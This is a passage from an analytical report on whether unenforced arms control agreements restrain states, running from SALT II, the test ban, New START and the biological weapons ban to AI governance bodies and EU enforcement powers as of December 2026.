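Perhaps neither side wanted much more than SALT II allowed. The limits left room for most of what both militaries planned and, as Downs and colleagues complained, for a large increase in warheads. The retired submarine is also weaker evidence than it looks, because when Reagan announced in May 1986 that he would no longer be bound by SALT II, he still retired two more old submarines, which were too expensive to overhaul. That November the United States passed the limit of 1,320 by equipping one more B-52 bomber with cruise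 missiles. The Soviet Union protested but said it would keep to the limits for the time being, and no arms race followed.

Each side also feared what the other might do without limits. The largest Soviet missile could have carried many more than the ten warheads that SALT II permitted, and American officials expected the Soviet Union to be able to add warheads faster than the United States could. This kind of reciprocity works just as well when the text is unratified, provided that both sides know what counts as a breach.

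### A test ban that never entered into force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, however small. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and any one of the nine that have not can block it indefinitely. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support is otherwise almost universal. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) counts 188 signatures, and Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that a 179th state recently ratified.

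Before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, states set off more than 2,000 nuclear explosions, or about 40 a year. Since it opened for signature, India and Pakistan each held a short series of tests in May 1998, and North Korea has tested six times, most recently in 2017. None of the three had signed. No signatory has openly tested in thirty years, which is an impressive record for a treaty that isn't in force. But the record also reflects a selection effect, since the states that most wanted to test stayed out.

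Most of the big nuclear powers had already stopped testing. The Soviet Union held its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992. The United States had run more than a thousand tests, and it could check its warheads with computer models and with experiments that stop short of a chain reaction. It lost little by a ban, which kept newer nuclear powers from catching up.

China's restraint is harder to explain this way. It had held only 45 tests, so it had far more to learn from another one. Hall (2026) recalls in *30 years later* that China and France strained the negotiations by announcing that they needed to finish some final tests. France finished in January 1996 and China in July, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature. Both seem to have treated the treaty as a deadline. France faced boycotts and protests over its tests in the Pacific, but these are unlikely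 to have moved the Chinese government. If China has really kept the ban, it has gone without useful knowledge for three decades. It has had a selfish reason to do so, since a Chinese test would have given the United States an excuse to resume its own.

### Detecting tests without punishing them

The test ban organisation in Vienna already runs most of the treaty's monitoring network, which will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories when complete. Three kinds of station detect shaking in the ground, explosions underwater and very low-pitched sounds in the air. A fourth kind samples the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can show that an explosion was nuclear. The network detected all six North Korean tests.

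The organisation passes its data to governments, which decide for themselves what happened. It cannot inspect a suspicious site until the treaty enters into force, and even then 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve. The treaty sets no fixed penalty for violations. Other members could suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures or take the matter to the United Nations.

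On 22 June 2020 the network recorded two tiny tremors, 12 seconds apart, in western China. In *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, DiNanno (2026), the American under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of holding a nuclear test on the day of the tremors and hiding it by decoupling, which means muffling the shock, usually by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. China denied it. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) quotes the head of the test ban organisation as saying that the network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima was about thirty times that size. The two tremors were far below the threshold, so the data could not show what had caused them.

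The United States has also long accused Russia of conducting very small tests. If these accusations are true, the ban has not stopped either country from testing, but it has kept their tests so small that no independent monitor can confirm them. A state learns less from such tests than from a full-sized explosion. On-site inspections might settle the matter, but they can't take place because some states, including the United States, have not ratified the treaty.

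Donald Trump had already used the alleged tests as grounds for a threat. In late October 2025 he ordered American nuclear tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, noted that he gave the order to the Department of War, which does not test nuclear weapons. The energy secretary, whose department conducts nuclear tests, said within days that the planned tests would involve no nuclear explosions. Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, reports that the United States later blew up a tunnel with conventional explosives to get better at detecting hidden tests. As of 9 October 2026, according to the Arms Control Association, no state was openly violating the ban.

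### New START after its expiry

New START, which entered into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also required them to exchange data and allow on-site inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine, but promised to respect the caps. The United States declared 1,419 warheads on 662 missiles and bombers as of that March, according to *United States nuclear weapons, 2024* (2024). The State Department later judged that Russia had stayed close to the warhead limit during 2024 and might at times have slightly exceeded it. The caps therefore roughly held for three years with almost no cooperation on verification, even though the United States was arming Ukraine against Russia's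 invasion.

The treaty permitted only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep its main limits for a year after it expired. Trump called this a good idea, but Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026) reports that the United States never formally replied. On the day the treaty expired, Axios' *U.S. and Russia agree to observe New START nuclear pact after expiration* (2026) reported that American and Russian envoys in Abu Dhabi had worked out a plan to observe it for at least six more months, if both presidents approved.

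The Kremlin confirmed an understanding that both sides would act responsibly, but its spokesman said any extension would have to be formal (Isachenkov and Keaten). Trump announced he wanted a new and better treaty instead. On 17 February, a senior State Department official, asked about the supposed deal, replied, "I know of no such agreement." The envoys probably discussed a handshake deal, but there is no evidence that Trump approved it.

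On 11 February, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, had already told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. This promise relied on simple reciprocity, without a treaty or even an agreement.

DiNanno gave two main reasons for dropping New START's limits. One was China, which never belonged to the treaty. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026. The other was Russia's short-range nuclear weapons, which the treaty did not cover. In 1991 George H.W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev announced large cuts in such weapons through parallel statements that were not legally binding. DiNanno says that the United States kept its commitments and that Russia disregarded its own.

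That overstates the Russian failure. Most estimates of the Soviet short-range arsenal in 1991 are well over 10,000 warheads, whereas Gebara (2026), in testimony to a House committee, put Russia's at about 2,000. The promise may have contributed little to this cut, because many of the warheads removed were old and Russia could not afford to maintain them in the 1990s. Nobody could check how far Russia had kept the promise, because the 1991 statements provided for no inspections.

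By late September 2026, there was no sign that the United States or Russia had added warheads after New START expired, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*. Kristensen and Korda estimate that deployed warheads worldwide rose by about 100, to 4,012, during 2025, but this was before the treaty expired and mostly reflects a new assessment of Russian forces. In *United States nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that the United States had about 1,770 deployed warheads in February. That figure does not show a breach of the old cap of 1,550, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead and left out short-range weapons.

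The absence of a visible increase is weak evidence of restraint because the official data on both arsenals ended with the treaty. Lewis and Stein expect that the first extra warheads would go to sea on submarines, where Russia could not count them. They also doubt that a promise to keep the limits means much without the treaty's definitions, since each side could decide for itself which weapons counted.

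Adding warheads is also slow and expensive, especially on land. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could at most double the warheads on its land-based missiles, from 400 to 800, and that this would need money and staff it cannot spare. It could add 800 to 900 warheads to its submarines somewhat faster. The replacement for the American land-based missile is at least four years late and 81 per cent over its original budget, and Russia's newest heavy missile is more than eight years late. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the US Air Force is ready to add warheads if the president orders it. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START, has warned the Senate that Russia might win a race to add warheads. A few months of apparent restraint could therefore come from Lavrov's promise,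 fear of the other side's response or ordinary delays, and the public evidence cannot show which.

Negotiations had not begun by the end of September, when the Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday". On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no numbers or date and seems to require nothing beyond holding a meeting. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

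### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, legally binds its members but has no penalty clause. It recognises five nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. Those members must let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear material. If the agency finds a violation, it reports to the Security Council, which decides what to do. A member may leave on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

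North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 under pressure from the Soviet Union, which had promised it power reactors. It had 18 months to agree to inspections but took more than six years. During that time it ran a reactor at Yongbyon that produced plutonium, and the treaty hardly restrained it.

North Korea told inspectors who arrived in 1992 that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. The inspectors analysed samples from the site and concluded that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times. When the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste stores, North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, then suspended the notice one day before it was due to take effect. The Security Council asked it to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

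In 1994 North Korea removed fuel containing enough plutonium for about five bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon. The Clinton administration prepared plans for an air strike and pressed for sanctions. That October the two governments made a deal instead. North Korea would freeze its work at Yongbyon, with inspectors present, and stop building two larger reactors. The United States would supply fuel oil and arrange for two reactors less suited to making bombs. The freeze on plutonium lasted eight years, although North Korea secretly pursued uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb.

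The deal collapsed in late 2002, after the United States had confronted North Korea about the uranium and the oil shipments had stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. Finke points out that the United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate, but the Security Council took no action at the time.

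North Korea held its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. Over the next eleven years the Council banned most North Korean exports, including coal, seafood and textiles, and capped the country's oil imports. North Korea carried out five more tests in the same period. By January 2025 it had about 50 warheads, according to SIPRI. Russia voted for the sanctions but has since become North Korea's ally, and in March 2024 it vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them.

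Critics of the NPT say that it stopped only states that did not want nuclear weapons. Its defenders can cite North Korea, which wanted them badly but tested a bomb only 21 years after joining the treaty, though the treaty can't be credited with all of that delay. The reactor at Yongbyon started up only in 1986, so North Korea could hardly have tested before the early 1990s even without the treaty. The clearest delay is the eight-year freeze, which the United States secured with oil and a promise of reactors after threatening sanctions and considering an attack.

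The NPT still contributed to the delay. It brought in the inspectors who caught the false declaration in 1992, when North Korea had very little plutonium. Without them, the crisis would probably have come later and with more bombs at stake. The freeze also had a lasting effect on the two larger reactors, which could have produced enough plutonium for perhaps 30 bombs a year. They decayed during the freeze, and North Korea never finished them. About one decade is a more defensible estimate of the delay than two, and much of that delay was due to the bargain rather than the treaty.

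Other NPT members also wanted nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan both had secret weapons programmes in the 1970s, and the United States made them stop by threatening to withdraw its support. These cases contradict the claim that no member wanted nuclear weapons, but they are better evidence that expected punishment restrains states than that the treaty's text does.

In their 2016 article *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after a statistical correction for the fact that states uninterested in such weapons are more willing to join. As with von Stein's work on the IMF, the result depends on how well the correction captures unmeasured motives.

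Enforcement can also strengthen a state's motive to build nuclear weapons. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and joined attacks on Libya in 2011 and Iran in 2025, and none of the three had nuclear weapons. North Korean officials have cited Iraq and Libya as proof that their country was right to build its own.

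## Have bans without inspections held back new technologies?

The United States and the Soviet Union owned thousands of nuclear warheads before they agreed to limit them, and by then officers, factories and war plans depended on them. Governments might find it easier to give up a weapon that hardly anyone has built. If so, an early ban could last with little enforcement, because few states would be tempted to break it. The obvious examples are the bans on biological weapons, on nuclear weapons in orbit and on lasers designed to blind people, none of which set up an inspection body or prescribed penalties.

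### A ban on germ weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. Its parties may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs and toxins of types and in quantities that they cannot justify by a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines. They also had to destroy their existing weapons. An article from IDSA (2024), an Indian defence institute, argues that defining the banned items by their purpose has kept the ban up to date as science changed. A list of forbidden germs would have missed anything scientists created later.

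Britain's original draft also banned research and provided for on-site checks. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they settled the final wording. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and the United States had little reason to insist on them. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, when officials saw little military use for it, and the country still had its nuclear weapons. Britain, Canada and France had closed their programmes in the 1950s, according to NTI. But *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC* (2016) notes that Sweden criticised the lack of verification during the talks and France at first refused to join because of it.

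A member that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. Nobody used this procedure until 2022, when Russia accused the United States of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. Only China voted with Russia for an investigation.

### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the convention, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research and production sites, spread across three ministries and a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At least seven factories were ready to start making germ weapons if war approached, and together they could have produced thousands of tons within a year. In their history *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and the arms control scholar Raymond Zilinskas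 write that the programme had a workforce of 65,000 and lasted 65 years.

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) traces the expansion of the Soviet programme largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Politburo and knew that Soviet genetics had fallen far behind the West's. He reportedly said that the party's leaders would pay nothing for ten new medicines but would fully support one new weapon. Generals who wanted to keep the old programme alive could also argue that the United States had only pretended to stop and had moved its work to universities and private companies.

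Until 1971 American agencies encouraged this suspicion through a deception campaign, using a double agent to tell the Soviet Union that the United States still had a secret programme. Leitenberg calls the campaign foolish but concludes from interviews with former Soviet officials that it did not affect the decision. Openness did not help much either. When a Soviet delegation toured the American army's former biological laboratories in August 1972, the Soviet health minister complained that the visit was superficial.

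The Soviet Union continued the programme despite the ban. Zilinskas reports that officials kept it more secret than the nuclear programme because it was about to become illegal. This secrecy made the weapons less useful, since a government cannot deter an attack with an arsenal it denies having.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* recounts that the government refused to let independent scientists investigate. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but some Western scientists believed the meat explanation for years. Outsiders learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to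 Britain.

American and British leaders and diplomats then pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about it and repeatedly denied that it existed. The two governments mostly kept the matter private and imposed no sanctions, while they wanted his cooperation on German reunification and nuclear cuts. Inspectors might have found the programme years earlier, but the two governments might still have decided that punishing the Soviet Union for it would do them too much harm.

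Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme existed in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia also agreed to let American and British experts visit its military biological sites, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Western money and visits helped convert many of the civilian sites to peaceful work. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg and Zilinskas wrote, and Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have said that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

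Other states also violated the convention. South Africa, a party since 1975, ran a much smaller programme than the Soviet Union's in the 1980s. Iraq had signed the convention but not ratified it when it filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991.

### The missing inspectors

Because of these discoveries, members started negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995. The draft combined compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones. Its supporters wanted a government that was considering a secret programme to be less sure it could hide one, though they did not expect inspectors to find every hidden laboratory.

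By July 2001 more than 50 of the roughly 55 states taking part supported the chairman's text as the basis for a deal, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The United States then rejected it, saying the protocol would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put national security and business secrets at risk (*Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The objection had some force, because the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and staff can clean it before inspectors arrive. But this is a stronger argument against expecting inspections to catch cheats than against using them to deter cheats. The talks might have failed anyway, since several other governments were holding out for concessions.

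The United States seemed to change course on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the country would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described this as an abrupt break with decades of tepid American statements and noted that Russia had called the idea "brilliant".

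The United States then published no plan and submitted no paper, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), by a longtime observer of the convention's meetings. At a lunchtime event in Geneva that December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno suggested that AI could flag worrying research, help governments complete their voluntary declarations and improve the screening of DNA orders. He mentioned verification only in his last paragraph and did not connect it to AI. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* argues that AI could help members compare and interpret information but cannot create a verification system they have not agreed to. Software might detect that a laboratory buys more equipment than its publications explain, but inspectors would still need permission to enter.

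Members have meanwhile been negotiating a wider package of reforms. By late August 2026 they had agreed on 93.5 per cent of the draft text, at least informally, and on almost all of its passage about verification, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). These figures overstate the talks' progress. The draft discussed in December 2025 would only have created another working group to develop verification measures, and in August the United States was still questioning the words "legally-binding". Every member also has to accept the whole text, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions.

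The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026, and delegates had five days to finish before a review conference in 2027. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told them in a message that the convention had helped to prevent a catastrophe for fifty years but still had no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

The convention has 190 parties, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, and no state openly claims to have biological weapons. CBW Events gives the convention a major part of the credit for keeping them from spreading as widely as many people feared. But a state could have them secretly, and an American government report in April 2025 raised concerns about research in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to The Washington Times (2025). Germ weapons also have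 serious drawbacks unrelated to any treaty. They take days to work, sunlight kills many of the germs, and a contagious weapon can infect the army that used it.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

In July 1962 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The blast put out street lights in Hawaii, and the radiation it left behind ruined several satellites. By then both superpowers could put heavy objects into orbit, and people feared that the two countries would soon station bombs there.

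The Outer Space Treaty, in force since October 1967, forbids states from placing nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or elsewhere in space. It does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or long-range missiles that pass through space on their way to a target. Parties may visit one another's bases on the Moon but have no right to inspect a satellite before or after its launch. The US Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to none.

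The senators were giving up little. A bomb in orbit passes over its target only at certain times, while a missile on the ground can be launched at any moment. Ground-based missiles were also cheaper, more accurate and easier to control at the time. The United States could track objects in orbit, although it could not see what they carried.

The Soviet Union soon took advantage of the rule's limits by developing a missile that would enter orbit and then brake before completing a full circuit of the Earth, so that it could approach the United States from the south, where there were few warning radars. In November 1967, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said that this did not violate the treaty because the warhead would not complete an orbit and the tests had carried no nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union kept 18 launchers for these missiles from about 1969 until 1983. China tested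 a similar method in 2021 with a glider that circled the Earth before descending.

No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon into full orbit, but the reasons for wanting one have changed. Thousands of satellites now carry military communications, including the Starlink network that Ukraine's army relies on, and one nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable many of them at once. In February 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty if deployed, and officials later said they meant a nuclear device. They linked the project to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia launched in 2022 into an unusual, high-radiation orbit. Russia said the satellite was testing electronics, and Putin said his country opposed nuclear weapons in space.

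Even if the accusation is true, Russia has not yet broken this part of the treaty, which forbids placing such weapons in orbit but not developing them. The United States and Japan tried to close that gap with a Security Council resolution urging states not to develop them. On 24 April 2024, thirteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it, arguing that the Council should call for a ban on all weapons in space. The veto alone is weak evidence that Russia is building such a weapon.

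Russia has good reasons besides the treaty to hesitate. The explosion would damage Russian and Chinese satellites as well as American ones, and it might start a nuclear war. If Russia never deploys the weapon, nobody will be able to say how much the treaty contributed.

### Lasers designed to blind

By the early 1990s a soldier could carry a laser strong enough to burn the retina of someone a kilometre away. The United States had about ten projects for laser weapons that could damage eyes. The most advanced, the Laser Countermeasure System, fitted on a rifle, and the army described it as a device for finding and disabling enemy sights. In 1995 a Chinese state company was advertising the ZM-87, a tripod-mounted laser, at arms fairs for uses that included injuring eyes.

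Sweden and the Red Cross had pressed for a ban since the 1980s, but the United States resisted. Human Rights Watch then publicised the American projects, and members of Congress complained. On 1 September 1995 the Defense Department renounced lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. In October the army cancelled the Laser Countermeasure System, and that month a conference in Vienna adopted the *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, which entered into force in 1998. China stopped making the ZM-87 around 2000, reportedly after building 22.

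The protocol bans using or transferring these weapons but not making or keeping them, so the United States could have kept the Laser Countermeasure System in storage without breaching it. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 2009, so the protocol's legal force cannot explain the decisions of 1995. The negotiations and the campaign around them are a better explanation, which fits Hoffman and Poirier's suspicion that much of a treaty's effect comes before it binds anyone.

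Low military value also made the decision easier. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke weakens it, and a rifle already stops an enemy soldier well enough. The United States had an extra reason to want a ban, because cheap Chinese lasers could have blinded the pilots and the gunners with magnifying sights on whom it depended heavily. But the army had been about to buy its rifle-mounted laser, so at least some officials thought it was useful. Without the campaign, the United States would probably have fielded at least a few.

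The ban also affected which lasers engineers developed. Armies still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and confuse sensors. They also use dazzlers, which briefly overwhelm a person's vision, and American troops pointed these at drivers approaching checkpoints in Iraq. Designers try to make dazzlers too weak to cause lasting injury, but that limit is hard to enforce. In 2018 the United States complained that lasers from a Chinese base in Djibouti had caused minor eye injuries to two American airmen, which China denied.

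### Why one ban failed so badly

The Soviet Union broke the biological weapons ban on an enormous scale, but nobody is known to have broken the other two bans comparably. The weapons differed in several ways that could explain this.

| | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons in orbit | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness when banned | Doubtful, but some Soviet scientists and generals wanted them | Low against targets on the ground, higher now against satellites | Modest |
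| Could others see a breach? | Rarely, because the work looks like medical research | They can see the launch and the orbit but not the payload | They could see the injuries but not a stockpile |
| Ready substitute | Nuclear and chemical weapons | Missiles on land and in submarines | Guns and dazzlers |

Access to substitute weapons explains the least about whether states obeyed these bans, since the Soviet Union built biological weapons despite having plenty of nuclear and chemical ones. Visibility seems to matter more. A state could hide a biological weapons factory for decades, but it could hardly use an orbital bomb or a blinding laser unnoticed. However, three cases are too few to separate the effect of visibility from that of usefulness, and a state could also have hidden a warehouse of blinding lasers.

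The Soviet case also shows why it is risky to say that nobody wants a weapon, since a weapon of little use to a country can still be very useful to an institute. Soviet planners already had nuclear weapons and were divided over whether biological weapons would add anything. But Ovchinnikov needed money for genetics, and the officers in charge of the old programme needed a reason to keep it.

### Is it better to ban a technology early?

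The British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma in 1980 that applies to any early ban. Governments that ban a technology while it is young can still change its course, but they do not know what harm it will do. If they wait until they know, the technology will have become expensive to change.

The ban on biological weapons came too late to prevent the Soviet programme, which dated from 1928 and already had laboratories, a test island and a general to defend it. The United States also had a large programme, but closed it before there was a treaty. The ban probably had more influence on states that had not started. Nobody can openly sell a germ bomb, recruit biologists to design one or build a military career on it, so a government that wants one has to develop it alone and in secret. The ZM-87's brief appearance on the market suggests that an open trade in blinding lasers was beginning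 when they were banned. If few states want a weapon, a ban can keep the number that acquire it small.

However, the surviving bans are a biased sample. In 1899 governments at The Hague banned dropping explosives from balloons, but only for five years. The American delegate William Crozier had argued against a permanent ban because aircraft might one day become accurate enough to shorten wars. Governments renewed the ban in 1907, but France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join, and in 1911 Italy dropped the first bombs from an aeroplane, in Libya. Although the ban had come early enough, it did not survive once aircraft looked useful.

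Atomic weapons were even harder to ban, because one state already had them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews how scholars have used this history. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control all dangerous nuclear work and no state could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected it, apparently because it saw the plan as a way to preserve the American lead. It proposed instead that states first ban and destroy atomic weapons, without strong inspection, and the United States refused. Governments thus considered an enforced ban and an unenforced one when the technology was a year old, but could agree on neither.

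Stanciuc (2026), in *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*, reports that the head of the AI company Anthropic proposed a ban on AI bioweapons in September 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make biological weapons with any tool, so another general promise by states would add little. Berman (2026), in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, argues that members could confirm that the convention covers synthetic biology without reopening the treaty. Breaches may also become harder to find because, as INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* (2025) points out, a biological weapon may now consist of data, design software and ordinary DNA orders, with no single object to inspect. Berman proposes that DNA manufacturers check every order and customer. This requires no access to military laboratories, but it would not stop a state that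 can make its own DNA.

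## What can international AI bodies do without enforcement powers?

No treaty in force sets worldwide rules for AI. By December 2026, governments had created an expert panel, a reporting scheme for companies and several series of talks, none of which could punish a state. The European Union could fine AI companies and take their models off its market, but it relied on courts and powers that no worldwide body had.

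### The arrangements in December 2026

| Arrangement | Does it bind? | Who belongs? | Who checks? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Not yet in force | 21 signatories, one of which has ratified | National authorities and a conference of the parties | Discussion, but no penalty |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No | 40 experts; all 193 UN members | Nobody | They set no rules to break |
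| G7 Hiroshima process | No | G7 governments, and companies that choose to report | Companies report on themselves | Nothing |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons | Undecided | 128 states | Undecided | Undecided |
| Manchester Compact | Only a proposal | Britain will seek support through the G20 | Independent checkers, not yet specified | Not yet specified |
| EU AI Act | Yes | 27 member states, and any company that sells AI there | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | Fines and loss of market access |

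The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the European Union, opened its convention on artificial intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) calls it the first legally binding treaty of its kind, but it is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists only one, by the EU in May 2026, and the EU is not a member. Even if four more states ratified in December 2026, the convention could not enter into force before April 2027.

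The convention applies mainly to governments' own use of AI. Each party may either apply the same obligations to private companies or deal with them through other measures. Norway has said it will apply the obligations to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU has declared that it will apply the obligations through its AI Act, which it passed before signing the convention. The EU could therefore comply fully even if the convention changed nothing about its conduct.

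The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution adopted without a vote, set up both UN bodies. The panel writes an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue, where governments, companies and campaigners discuss AI, first met in Geneva in July 2026 and has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

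The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima process in 2023 and wrote a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. Since 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published companies' answers to a questionnaire about how they follow the code. Officials updated this reporting scheme in May 2026. A month later, however, the G7 leaders did not mention the process in any of the texts from their summit (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

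Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They used the same convention to ban blinding lasers in 1995. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block one. On 21 November 2026, states failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty because the United States, Russia and other military powers objected, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). They told a group of government experts to draft a text in 2027 and 2028 but left open whether it would be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

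Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, proposed the Manchester Compact in a speech on 30 November 2026, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Burnham wants governments to agree on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Britain will promote the compact during its G20 presidency in 2027. The compact has no agreed text yet, so it is unclear whether it would bind its members.

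China is setting up a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it in July 2026. A government that finds one forum's standards too strict may soon be able to join another.

### Why the European Union can punish companies

The EU also rests on treaties between states, but its members have given it powers they have not given to the UN, such as passing laws that apply directly in all 27 countries. The European Commission, its executive, supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks. The Commission's powers over these models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its maker to reduce a risk and restrict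 the model's sale. It can also fine the maker up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. If it loses and doesn't pay, national authorities can collect the money much as they would any other court-ordered debt. But most companies would probably pay without being forced to, because they want to keep selling to the EU's about 450 million people.

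The EU can also put pressure on its own members. In 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day for disobeying an order about disciplining judges. Poland refused to pay, so the Commission deducted the fines from money the EU owed it. The UN cannot do this to a large country, because it depends on its members' contributions and does not pay them large subsidies.

These powers are weaker outside the EU. Clearview AI, an American company that collected photographs of faces from the internet, received fines totalling more than €90 million from the Italian, Greek, French and Dutch data protection authorities between 2022 and 2024. It has no office in the EU and has apparently not paid. A company can also leave the EU market or stay out of it. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next models for images and text from the EU because the rules were too unpredictable.

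The AI Act does not apply to military or national security uses, or to most research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission therefore has much less power over a dangerous model that a company keeps for its own researchers than over a weaker one that the company sells. The Commission has no power over what the American or Chinese armed forces build.

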